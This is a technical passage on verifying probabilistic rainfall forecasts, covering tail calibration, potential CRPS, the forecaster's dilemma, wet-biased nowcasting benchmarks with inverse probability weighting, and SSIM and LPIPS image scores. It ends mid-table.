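The expected CRPS of a forecast exceeds that of the true distribution by the integral of the squared difference between their cumulative distribution functions. If a forecast mixes a share λ of another distribution into the true one, this difference is λ times as large as for the other distribution alone, and the excess score is λ² times as large. The heavy-tailed distribution alone would score 0.26 mm worse than the true one, so a 1% share of it raises the expected CRPS by only 0.000026 mm, on a score of 5 mm. The twCRPS above 50 mm also barely separates the two forecasts, since the mixture scores only about 0.002% worse.

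The general proof needs only a few steps. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and F = λH + (1 − λ)G the mixture. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when the truth is G. Because the score is proper, F is the best forecast if F is also the truth, so S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F). Each side is an average over the two parts of the mixture:

λS(F, H) + (1 − λ)S(F, G) ≤ λS(G, H) + (1 − λ)S(G, G).

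Propriety also means that S(F, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. But for any λ > 0, H dominates the far tail of F, because H's exceedance probabilities fall more slowly than G's.

Attempts to score a forecast of the tail index, which describes how quickly a heavy tail falls, fail because of the same property. A mixture of distributions has the tail index of its heavier-tailed part, however small that part's share. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no scoring function can make the true index the uniquely best one to report. The same is true of the largest possible precipitation amount.

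### Finite thresholds and several scores

Comparisons at a finite threshold remain valid despite the theorem. The Brier score at 50 mm still rewards the correct probability of exceeding 50 mm. A city that closes an underpass at 50 mm can use that probability without knowing how the distribution behaves at 500 mm. Similarly, the quantile score at the 99th percentile still rewards the correct 99th percentile. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical questions often concern a high percentile, which is less extreme than the tail index and easier to score.

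*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) points out that the same argument applies to the variance, so the result is not specific to extremes. Mixing a tiny share of a very wide distribution into a forecast can give it any variance while barely changing its expected score. No score can test a range that the data don't reach. In the example above, a ten-year test would probably contain no day above 200 mm, whichever distribution was correct.

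The remaining option is to assume that the far tail follows a pattern visible in the largest observations, which makes the ranking of forecasts only as reliable as that assumption. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) does this for tails that fall roughly as a power of the amount, applying proper scores to the largest observations after rescaling them.

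Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not solve the problem either, even though a forecast that one score fails to catch could do badly on another. Suppose every forecast with too heavy a tail had a gap of ε or more on at least one score in a collection. Then, by the inequality above, S(G, H) − S(H, H) must be at least ε(1 − λ)/λ for some score in the collection. This bound is 999ε for λ = 0.001 and grows without limit as λ shrinks.

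For the CRPS and related scores, this difference is the same if the forecast and the truth swap places. If a collection of such scores detected every tail that was too heavy, its worst-case penalty for each of those tails would therefore be infinite, and it could not rank a slightly wrong tail above a very wrong one.

### Two checks for tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the calibration of the tail directly. The evaluator chooses a high threshold t and makes two checks:

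- **Occurrence:** Divide the number of observations above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. The ratio should be close to 1. A higher value means that the forecasts understate the risk.
- **Severity:** For each observation y above t, compute z = (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)), where F is that day's cumulative forecast distribution. This is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and y. The values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tail is too light.

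The formal definition requires both conditions to hold as the threshold rises towards the largest possible amount, but in practice evaluators check a few thresholds that still leave enough cases.

Suppose a town gets more than 50 mm on 1% of days, and the amount above 50 mm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 mm. A forecaster issues the same distribution every day. It is exactly right up to 50 mm, but the mean excess above 50 mm is only 5 mm. The expected results over 10,000 days are:

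| Threshold | Observed days above it | Sum of forecast probabilities | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 60 mm | 61 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 70 mm | 37 | 1.8 | 20 |

The usual calibration histogram would show nothing wrong, because with 20 bars, each covers 5% of the forecast distribution, and the whole error lies inside the top bar. The expected CRPS is only 0.00045 mm worse than that of the true distribution. The severity check reveals the problem even at 50 mm, where the occurrence ratio is perfect. About 56 of the 100 observations above 50 mm have a z above 0.9, compared with ten for a calibrated forecast.

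The severity check is also not enough on its own. A forecaster who doubled every exceedance probability from 50 mm upwards would pass it, because the distribution of amounts given an exceedance would not change. The occurrence ratio, however, would be 0.5.

Errors can also cancel so that a forecast is exactly calibrated overall but not in the tail. In an example adapted from Allen and colleagues, every day brings between 0 and 40 mm of rain, with all amounts equally likely. On a random half of days, the forecaster gives a 50% chance of no rain and spreads the rest evenly up to 40 mm. On the other days, the forecaster spreads all the probability evenly from 0 to 80 mm. Observations fall in the upper half of the forecast distribution on the first set of days and in the lower half on the second, so the combined histogram is flat. But the true chance of more than 36 mm is 10%, while the forecasts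 give 5% or 55%, an average of 30%.

The severity check needs an adjustment for ensembles because few members may exceed the threshold. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) randomises the z values to account for the steps between members and differences in ensemble size. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* found that several leading machine-learning ensembles were uncalibrated for near-surface temperature and precipitation, especially for extremes.

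### Nearly equal scores, different tails

Choosing a forecast model by CRPS alone can favour the one with the worse tail. Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2017 and 2018. They corrected the ECMWF ensemble once with a logistic distribution, a common choice for rain, and once with a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. They fitted both by minimising the CRPS. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, and the extreme-value version was far better calibrated at 5, 10 and 15 mm.

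The extreme-value version failed some tests. Its severity values differed significantly from an even spread at 5 and 10 mm, and its occurrence ratio differed significantly from 1 at 15 mm (p = 0.04). These tests probably overstate the evidence against this version because they treat all forecasts as independent, although one storm can affect many stations. The study also provides little evidence about rain that causes floods, because its thresholds were modest. Rain exceeded 15 mm on about 0.5% of days, or roughly two days a year.

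Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found even larger differences between models of identical design in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They trained a neural network 100 times on the same British wind data, changing only the random elements of training. The CRPS and overall calibration barely varied, but above 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile, some networks were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated.

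Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, cannot replace a score, because a forecaster who always issues the correct long-run distribution passes both checks. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, such as weather types. The long-run forecast would then fail if the risk differed between groups, but each group would contain fewer extremes.

### Training for a calibrated tail

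Wessel and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the training loss. Let m be the number of observations above the threshold, O the occurrence ratio and z₍₁₎ to z₍ₘ₎ the severity values in ascending order. The penalty is

(1/m) Σ |O × z₍ᵢ₎ − i/m|,

which is close to zero if the forecasts pass both checks. They compared this with adding the twCRPS to the loss instead. The table shows the change in each measure relative to training on the CRPS alone, with positive numbers meaning improvement. Both added terms had a weight of 5, but they are on different scales, so equal weights don't mean equal emphasis.

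| Model | Added term | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −1.2% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | twCRPS | −0.1% | +0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −0.7% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | twCRPS | −0.1% | +0.3% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −2.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative | twCRPS | −0.2% | +0.4% | +1% | +49% |

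The 187% loss in overall calibration was small in absolute terms, because the linear model was already well calibrated overall, and the absolute gain in the tail was larger. The 4.8% loss in CRPS is harder to dismiss.

The tail penalty made the twCRPS worse for all three models, even as their tails became better calibrated. This can happen because the penalty doesn't reward a model for distinguishing windy days from calm ones, and a model can become better calibrated by losing some of that ability. Adding the twCRPS gave most of the benefit with almost no downside, and for the neural network it worked far better than the tail penalty. Some of the 100 networks already had good tails, and the penalty tended to make those slightly worse.

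Wessel and colleagues also tested a penalty on severity alone. The severity values became more even, but every other measure got much worse because the model no longer had to predict the probability of an extreme correctly. All these results are for wind, so the trade-offs could be different for rain.

### Potential scores

A badly calibrated forecast can still contain useful information. If a model forecasts 20 mm whenever 60 mm falls, a user who knows its history can still prepare for 60 mm. A potential score measures this information by statistically correcting the forecast before scoring it. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) introduced the potential CRPS for models that issue a single value.

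The correction assumes only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower chance of exceeding any amount. Take six days, sorted by forecast:

| Forecast | Observed | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| 4 mm | 8 mm | 3 or 8 mm, equally likely |
| 6 mm | 3 mm | 3 or 8 mm, equally likely |
| 9 mm | 30 mm | 10 or 30 mm, equally likely |
| 12 mm | 10 mm | 10 or 30 mm, equally likely |
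| 20 mm | 60 mm | 60 mm |

At a threshold of 5 mm, the outcomes in order are no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes. The "yes" at a forecast of 4 mm and the "no" at 6 mm are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them and gives both days a 50% chance. Isotonic distributional regression does the same at every threshold, which produces a full distribution for each day. These distributions have the lowest average CRPS on these data of any set that keeps the required order. EasyUQ is the version that uses a single forecast value as its input.

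The original forecasts have an average CRPS of 12 mm, which equals the mean absolute error for single-valued forecasts. After correction, the average is 2.1 mm, which is the potential CRPS. A second model that tripled every forecast would have an average CRPS of 9 mm before correction but the same potential CRPS, because only the order of the forecasts matters. The potential CRPS is zero if the observed amount never decreases as the forecast increases, and it can't be worse than the score of the long-run distribution of the test data.

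Gneiting and colleagues illustrated the benefit of the potential CRPS with 10,000 simulated cases. Three forecasters had the same information, but one reported the mean, one the median and one the 90th percentile. The mean had the best RMSE (7.58), the median the best absolute error (5.00) and the 90th percentile the best quantile score (1.43). All three had a potential CRPS of 3.52. The measure is meant to remove the advantage that RMSE gives to models trained on squared error.

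The same corrected distributions minimise the twCRPS at every fixed threshold. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define a potential twCRPS, which measures how informative a forecast is about extremes.

### What the correction hides

Many users, however, receive the original forecast. Someone who sees "20 mm" in an app can't know that 60 mm usually follows. Biegert and colleagues reply that a professional forecaster can learn such patterns and issue a warning even when the model's value is below the warning threshold. Gneiting and colleagues add that weather services routinely correct physics-based forecasts before publishing them. The potential score therefore suits a service that will correct the model's output, while someone who uses the output directly needs a score that penalises its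 bias. Gneiting and colleagues themselves call fixing a score in advance "principally superior" and recommend their method where a fixed score would put the models on unequal terms.

The correction is also optimistic because it is fitted to the same observations that are used to score it. In the six-day example, it turns the 20 mm forecast into a 100% chance of 60 mm, because 60 mm fell on the only day with that forecast. Even random forecasts would score at least as well as the long-run distribution. Gneiting and colleagues argue that a real ensemble has information that this simple correction lacks, which could offset the optimism. They tested pressure, temperature and wind, but not rain, and found that the potential CRPS of ECMWF's single forecast was close to the actual CRPS of its ensemble. It was somewhat better than the ensemble's score one day ahead and somewhat worse after a week.

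The optimism is larger for extremes. Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, using one machine-learning model and one physics-based model. This test also did not include rain. For pressure above the local 99th percentile one day ahead, the scores were about six times as high as when they fitted the correction to the 2020 data. The increase was similar for both models, and their ranking mostly stayed the same. The potential score may therefore be better for comparing how informative models are than for predicting how accurate their corrected forecasts will be.

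Rain poses a further problem because the correction uses only the forecast value at one location. If a model puts a storm in the next grid cell, the forecast there is informative, but the correction does not use it. There are also few extremes to learn from. Biegert and colleagues had 702 forecasts per grid cell and lead time, and only about seven of those would normally have an outcome above the 99th percentile.

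When EasyUQ is fitted to past data, it gives no probability to rain above the previous record, because it gives probability only to amounts in the data used to fit it. On later data, every model's corrected forecasts therefore get the same twCRPS above the record, equal to the amount by which the observation exceeds the record, or zero if it does not. The potential twCRPS can still differ between models, because its correction is fitted to the test data, which include any new records.

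## Experiments on testing only where it rained

Testing forecasts only on the days when extreme rain fell gives the best score to forecasters who always predict disaster. Forecasters tested this way can look unskilled if they report honest probabilities and skilled if they exaggerate, which Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. Such tests are tempting because extreme rain is rare, and journalists and public inquiries do much the same when they judge forecasts after a flood.

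In the flood town, 105 mm of rain falls on one day in ten and 5 mm on each of the other days. On flood days alone, the CRPS is 90 mm for A (all members at 15 mm), 81 mm for B (the true distribution) and 0 for C (all members at 105 mm). C scores best on flood days, but its average CRPS over all days is ten times B's.

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary flood model that predicted 10 large-scale floods when only 3 happened. The people who paid for its forecasts didn't know this, because its evaluation left out the false alarms.

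### How selection changes the best forecast

Suppose an evaluator gives each case a weight w(y) that depends on the amount of rain y that fell. Keeping only the days above 50 mm amounts to a weight of 1 above 50 mm and 0 below. If rain has the true density g and the original score S₀ is proper, the expected weighted score of a forecast F is

∫ w(y) g(y) S₀(F, y) dy.

Dividing w(y)g(y) by its integral gives a new density,

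f*(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

The expected weighted score is therefore a constant times the ordinary expected score when rain follows f*. Because S₀ is proper, the best forecast under the weighted score is f*, which gives more probability than the true distribution to the outcomes with the largest weights. The twCRPS avoids this problem because it weights thresholds instead of days.

Milder selection has the same effect. Suppose the evaluator keeps every flood day in the flood town but only one in nine ordinary days, so that floods make up half of the test. The formula then gives a best forecast with a 50% chance of a flood. Call this ensemble D, with five members at 5 mm and five at 105 mm:

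| Ensemble | Forecast chance of a flood | CRPS, all days | CRPS, selected days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 18 | 50 |
| B | 10% | 9 | 41 |
| C | 100% | 90 | 50 |
| D | 50% | 25 | 25 |

D is clearly the best on the selected days, although it gives a flood five times its true probability.

Selecting cases by their outcome also makes calibrated forecasts look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. The forecast for an item that sold nothing was positive, and therefore too high, while the day's best-selling items mostly sold more than forecast. Similarly, an evaluator who groups days by observed rain will usually find that the forecasts were too high on dry days and too low on the wettest days, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

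Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead. If the forecasts are calibrated, the days with a mean forecast of about 20 mm should average about 20 mm of rain. The evaluator must look at all the groups, because testing only the days with high forecasts would leave out the floods that the forecaster missed completely.

### A simulation in which the perfect forecaster loses

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases. For each, they drew a mean μ from a normal distribution with variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knew μ but not the outcome. A second forecaster always issued the outcome's long-run distribution. The third, called the extremist, knew μ but always added 2.5 to it, or 2.5 long-run standard deviations of the outcome.

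| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% | twCRPS above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst scores over all cases but the best scores on the largest 5% of outcomes. The extremist ranks last again under the twCRPS.

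The reversal happens because a very large outcome usually combines a high μ with a lucky second draw, which nobody could predict. Among cases with an outcome of 2, the perfect forecaster's mean averages 0.67, while the extremist's averages 3.17. The extremist's mean is closer to the outcome on average whenever the outcome exceeds 1.875.

The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases if μ accounted for enough of the variation. For squared error, their set-up implies that the extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on the largest 5% of outcomes only if the unpredictable part makes up more than about 61% of the variance. Selecting cases by outcome should therefore distort the scores less for radar forecasts ten minutes ahead than for forecasts of thunderstorms several days ahead.

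A simulation can prove that a test picks the wrong forecaster because the true distribution is known. But these results don't show how large the effect is for rain, because the simulated outcomes followed a normal distribution, whereas rain has many zeros and a long tail. Also, few real forecasters have a constant bias as large as the extremist's.

Lerch and colleagues found similar reversals in real forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. They compared four models' forecasts of inflation in the current quarter. The model with the worst CRPS over all quarters (0.170) had the best CRPS (0.203) on the roughly one in ten quarters with the highest inflation. The best model overall (0.143) came third on those quarters (0.236). All four models even seemed to predict high inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible because the current-quarter forecasts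 used more information. Under the twCRPS, the best overall model again ranked first. But there were only about 11 high-inflation quarters, so chance may have contributed to the changes in ranking.

### One rain model, two training sets and two test sets

Researchers who develop models for nowcasting, or forecasting rain from minutes to a few hours ahead, often use "wet-biased" datasets, which deliberately over-represent rainy cases. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences in a controlled experiment over Germany. Its diffusion model used satellite images from the previous 30 minutes to generate 20 possible radar maps for the present, 20 for 15 minutes later and 20 for 30 minutes later.

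The team divided the radar record for May to October into overlapping squares, each 128 km across. To build the wet-biased sets, they included each three-map sequence with a probability that depended on the rain observed in it:

a(y) = min{1, 0.004 + 2 × average of (1 − e^(−yⱼ))},

where yⱼ is the rain rate at pixel j in mm/h and the average covers all pixels in the three maps. A completely dry sequence had a 0.4% chance of inclusion, while one with 0.7 mm/h everywhere was certain to be included. This rule kept about 426,000 of the 6.2 million sequences from 2015 to 2018.

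They trained one version of the model on this set and another on a uniform random sample of the same size. They then tested both versions on a wet-biased set and a uniform set from 2020, each with 122,644 sequences. The thresholds of 10, 30 and 38 dBZ, the unit of radar echo strength, correspond to about 0.1, 2.6 and 9.5 mm/h:

| Score | Wet-trained model, uniform test | Wet-trained model, wet-biased test | Uniformly trained model, uniform test | Uniformly trained model, wet-biased test |
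|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, 0.1 mm/h | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Frequency bias, 2.6 mm/h | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Frequency bias, 9.5 mm/h | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| CSI, 0.1 mm/h | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.171 | 0.299 |
| CSI, 9.5 mm/h | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| twCRPS above 10 dBZ | 0.627 | 3.911 | 0.661 | 4.318 |

The wet-trained model predicted light rain 54% too often in ordinary weather, but the same model seemed to predict it 31% too rarely on the wet-biased test set. The 95% confidence intervals for the frequency bias, 1.41 to 1.71 and 0.67 to 0.72, are far apart. The model's CSI for light rain was nearly twice as high on the wet-biased set as in ordinary weather.

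Most of this change came from a drop in false alarms. The published CSI and frequency bias imply that the wet-trained model detected about 42% of the light rain on the uniform set and 45% on the wet-biased one, but the share of its rain predictions that were correct rose from about 27% to 65%. The wet-biased set left out most of the dry sequences, and therefore most of the places where a prediction of rain could be wrong.

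For heavier rain, the wet-trained model predicted too few events on both test sets. At 9.5 mm/h, its predictions fell short of the observed frequency by 31% on the uniform set and by 77% on the wet-biased set, so most of the larger shortfall came from the choice of test set. The model was still poor at placing heavy rain, with a CSI below 0.02 at this threshold on both sets.

The rank histograms also reversed. Metzl and colleagues summarised each one by the average position of the observation among the ensemble members, on a scale from −1 (always below them) to +1 (always above). For the wet-trained model, the average was −0.065 on the uniform set, which indicates that it forecast too much rain, and +0.260 on the wet-biased set, which indicates that it forecast too little. The uniformly trained model changed about as much, from −0.045 to +0.295, so the test set caused the reversal regardless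 of how the model was trained. The reversal also occurred when the team tested the wet-trained model over Italy.

The negative values on the uniform set came from light rain. They disappeared when the team left out pixels where the observation and every member were below about 0.5 mm/h, but the gap between the two test sets remained.

### The smaller effect of the training data

Selection also changes what a model learns. If x is the satellite input and p(y|x) the true distribution of rain given that input, the wet-biased training set follows

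p_train(y|x) = a(y) p(y|x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average inclusion probability for that input. This is the tilt formula again, with a(y) as the weight. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would over-predict rain in ordinary weather but seem perfectly calibrated on a test set selected with the same rule.

The real model fell well short of this ideal. On the wet-biased set, its frequency bias was below 1 at every threshold, whereas a perfect learner's would have been 1. Training on uniform data reduced the excess of light-rain predictions in ordinary weather by only 30%, from 54% to 38%. The rest of the excess must have had causes other than the selection of training data. Metzl and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity may be biased towards the more common light rain even when its training set contains extra heavy rain.

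In ordinary weather, training on extra rain also improved the twCRPS by 5% and raised the CSI at 9.5 mm/h from 0.010 to 0.017. The published figures imply that the share of heavy-rain predictions that were correct rose from about 3% to about 4%, so the higher CSI didn't come only from predicting heavy rain more often.

The evidence about training is weaker than the evidence about testing. Metzl and colleagues trained each version only once, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test weeks but not for randomness in training. That randomness can greatly affect results for extremes. When Wessel and colleagues trained the same wind model 100 times, its tail calibration varied widely. The reversal between test sets is better supported because it follows from theory and appeared in both versions of the model and in two countries.

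The size of the distortion would probably differ in other settings. The experiment covered only one type of model, one selection rule and the warmer half of the year. The model also had to infer rain from satellite images, and its scores barely changed between the present and 30 minutes ahead. A model that starts from radar has much better information about where it is raining, at least for the first few minutes, so selection may distort its scores less.

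### Recovering ordinary scores from a wet-biased set

An evaluator who knows each case's inclusion probability can undo the selection by giving it a weight of 1/a(y). The average score becomes

Σ S(Fᵢ, yᵢ)/a(yᵢ) ÷ Σ 1/a(yᵢ).

This is inverse probability weighting. In the flood town, where the evaluator kept every flood day and one in nine ordinary days, flood days get a weight of 1 and ordinary days a weight of 9. B's average becomes (81 + 9 × 1)/10 = 9 mm, the same as over all days, and D's remains 25 mm.

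The method worked well in the German experiment. For the wet-trained model, Metzl and colleagues estimated a light-rain frequency bias of 1.540 from the wet-biased set and 1.541 from the uniform set. The CSI for light rain was 0.198 from both sets, and the twCRPS was 0.635 from the wet-biased set and 0.627 from the uniform set. The confidence intervals were about equally wide.

The weights work only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of being included. If the evaluator had kept only flood days, no weighting could recover how the forecasts performed on the other days.

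### Tuning a model in the wrong direction

A misleading test can also lead developers to make a model worse. Metzl and colleagues showed this with classifier-free guidance, a common way to adjust diffusion models. The model makes one prediction with the satellite images and one without them, then multiplies the difference by a number called the guidance scale. A scale of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, while a larger one exaggerates the influence of the images. Developers who think their model is too dry might try a larger scale, because it produced more rain in this experiment:

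| Test set and score | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-biased: frequency bias, 0.1 mm/h | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Wet-biased: frequency bias, 9.5 mm/h | 0.23 | 0.71 | 2.25 |
| Wet-biased: CSI, 0.1 mm/h | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.495 |
| Wet-biased: twCRPS | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| Uniform: frequency bias, 0.1 mm/h | 1.54 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Uniform: frequency bias, 9.5 mm/h | 0.69 | 2.14 | 6.47 |
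| Uniform: CSI, 0.1 mm/h | 0.198 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| Uniform: twCRPS | 0.627 | 0.674 | 0.916 |

On the wet-biased set, most scores were best at a scale of 4. The only clear sign of a problem at that scale was that the model predicted the heaviest rain more than twice as often as it occurred. In ordinary weather, a scale of 4 made the twCRPS 46% worse, and the model predicted the heaviest rain more than six times as often as it occurred. A proper score with extra weight on rain therefore did not protect against the bias from selecting test cases.

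CSI did not reveal the problem even on the uniform set. At 9.5 mm/h, it rose from 0.017 at a scale of 1 to 0.031 at a scale of 4. When CSI is this low, an extra warning with only about a 1.7% chance of being correct is enough to raise it, so a model can improve its score by warning far too often. Inverse probability weighting of the wet-biased set gave almost the same values as the uniform set, so developers with only a wet-biased set could still have chosen the right scale.

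### Which benchmarks are wet-biased

SEVIR (Veillette, Samsi and Mattioli, 2020), a US storm dataset, is one of the most widely used nowcasting benchmarks. About 20% of its 20,393 events come from a national database of severe storms, and its creators chose the rest at random but with a preference for heavy rain. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) cites the severe storms as a reason SEVIR suits evaluating nowcasting models. *Just Weather Scoring* (October 2026) still uses it for its main evaluations.

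Inverse probability weighting can't correct SEVIR scores, because the probability of including each storm from the database is unknown. Munim and colleagues found that the first stage of CasCast predicted the heaviest rain in SEVIR far too rarely, but the German experiment suggests that the shortfall could be smaller in ordinary weather.

The evaluation of DGMR, a radar-based model from DeepMind and the UK Met Office, is an example of how to use a wet-biased test set properly. In *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) chose 66,851 test cases with a rule that favoured rain. About 31% of grid cells in the selected data were wet, compared with 11% in the full UK data. They recorded each case's probability of inclusion and used it to weight nearly all the scores. For both DGMR and one older method, they found no difference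 between the weighted CSI and the CSI on complete radar maps.

Ravuri and colleagues did not weight their rank histogram because their software could not apply the weights. They argue that a calibrated forecast should still produce a flat histogram. That would be true if they had selected cases using only information available at forecast time, but their rule also used the rain that fell during the forecast period. Metzl and colleagues point out that the unweighted histogram suggests that the forecasts contain too little rain, while a weighted comparison of forecast probabilities and observed frequencies suggests too much. Their own experiment produced the same contradiction.

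In *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023) favoured rainy cases even more strongly. They made a test case's chance of inclusion proportional to its total observed rain, whereas in the German and DGMR rules each pixel's contribution levelled off as the rain became heavier. They chose this rule because they wanted to forecast extreme rain. In the supplement, they also published results from a larger, uniformly sampled test set, so readers can check whether the findings hold in ordinary weather.

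Both studies also selected cases by outcome when they asked meteorologists to compare the models. Ravuri and colleagues took their cases from days that the Met Office's chief forecaster had identified as having heavy rain. For the US comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the 1,200 cases with the most rain falling at over 20 mm/h. In one part of that study, the meteorologists chose between forecasts without seeing what happened next, so they couldn't judge by hindsight. But the cases were still known extremes, so the results can't show which model would raise the most false alarms on quieter days.

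### The case for training on extra rain

The objections to wet-biased testing don't rule out wet-biased training. In the UK radar data, about 89% of grid cells are dry and fewer than 0.4% have more than 4 mm/h, so training on a uniform sample uses most of the computing time on cases with little or no rain. Ravuri and colleagues tried weighting the cases during training to undo the selection, but found no significant advantage and left the weights out. Metzl and colleagues defend wet-biased training as a trade-off, since their wet-trained model scored better for rain but was somewhat less well calibrated.

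They recommend testing and tuning on data that represent the conditions in which people will use the model, or weighting the scores if only a wet-biased set is available. An evaluator who wants more heavy rain in a test can also select cases using information available at forecast time, for example by including every occasion when the latest radar map already showed a thunderstorm. That test would include storms that faded as well as those that grew, but it would miss storms that developed from clear skies.

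## Image-similarity scores in distortion tests and nowcasting benchmarks

Many nowcasting researchers treat a sequence of radar maps as a video and judge forecasts with scores from image processing. The two most common are the structural similarity index measure (SSIM) and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). Researchers adopted them because networks trained on squared error produce blurred maps, and scores that compare one pixel at a time hardly penalise the blur.

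In *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss*, Yan, Foo and colleagues (2024) used videos of moving handwritten digits to trace the blur to unpredictable motion. They trained the same network, Earthformer, once on squared error and once on a loss that rewards sharp detail. When the digits followed complicated but fully determined paths, both versions had an LPIPS of about 0.009, where 0 means identical images. When the digits' velocity varied at random, LPIPS was 0.183 for the squared-error version and 0.089 for the other, although their mean absolute errors differed by only 2%.

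### How SSIM compares two maps

SSIM slides a small window across the forecast and the observed map and compares three properties inside it: the average, the variance and the pattern. For an observed window x and a forecast window y,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)],

where μ is the average, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. In the version that *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* uses, pixels near the centre of the window count most. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows, and 1 is perfect.

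If the forecast has the right pattern but half the right intensity everywhere, SSIM's two factors are each 0.8 and the score is 0.64, ignoring the constants. Doubling the intensity also gives 0.64. SSIM therefore penalises overforecasting and underforecasting by the same factor equally, whereas squared error penalises doubling four times as heavily as halving.

In the earlier two-cell example, 50 mm falls on one of two cells with equal probability. Over a window that covers just those cells, a forecast of 50 mm has an SSIM of 1 if it picks the right cell and −1 if it picks the wrong one, an average of 0. The smooth forecast of 25 mm in both cells also scores almost exactly 0, because it has no variance. SSIM removes the advantage that squared error gives to the smooth forecast, but it doesn't favour the realistic one.

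SSIM is 1 in any window that is dry in both the forecast and observed maps. Since most of a typical radar map is dry, correct forecasts of no rain can dominate the average. This probably contributes to the lower scores in wet weather. On the SEVIR storm dataset, CasCast had an SSIM of 0.780 over all events and 0.635 over the wettest fifth.

### How LPIPS compares them

LPIPS compares the two maps after passing them through an image-recognition network trained on photographs. At each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called features, which respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the forecast's list from the observation's, and adds up the weighted squares:

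LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ(x) − fₗₚ(y))‖².

Here l is the layer, p the position, Nₗ the number of positions and f the scaled list of features. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each feature by its own weight in w. Richard Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS in 2018, fitted these weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original.

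A blurred map has few sharp edges, so its features differ strongly from those of a real radar map. Changing the intensity can have much less effect, because the scaling step removes any factor that multiplies all the features at a position equally. The LPIPS network was also trained on colour photographs, while a radar map shows one physical quantity, and Yan and colleagues consider this mismatch a weakness.

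### Distorting one rain event

Yan and colleagues tested how the scores respond to known errors. They took a random rain event from radar data, distorted it in five ways and scored each result against the original. The pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The distortions were:

- a strong blur, with a standard deviation of 15 pixels;
- a shift of four pixels in each direction;
- a clockwise rotation of 5°;
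- brightening, which doubled every pixel above 0.5;
- darkening, which halved every pixel below 0.5.

| Distortion | Mean squared error, thousandths | SSIM | LPIPS | Mean CSI | Pooled CSI, 16-pixel blocks | FSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 2.18 | 0.849 | 0.366 | 0.503 | 0.421 | 0.511 |
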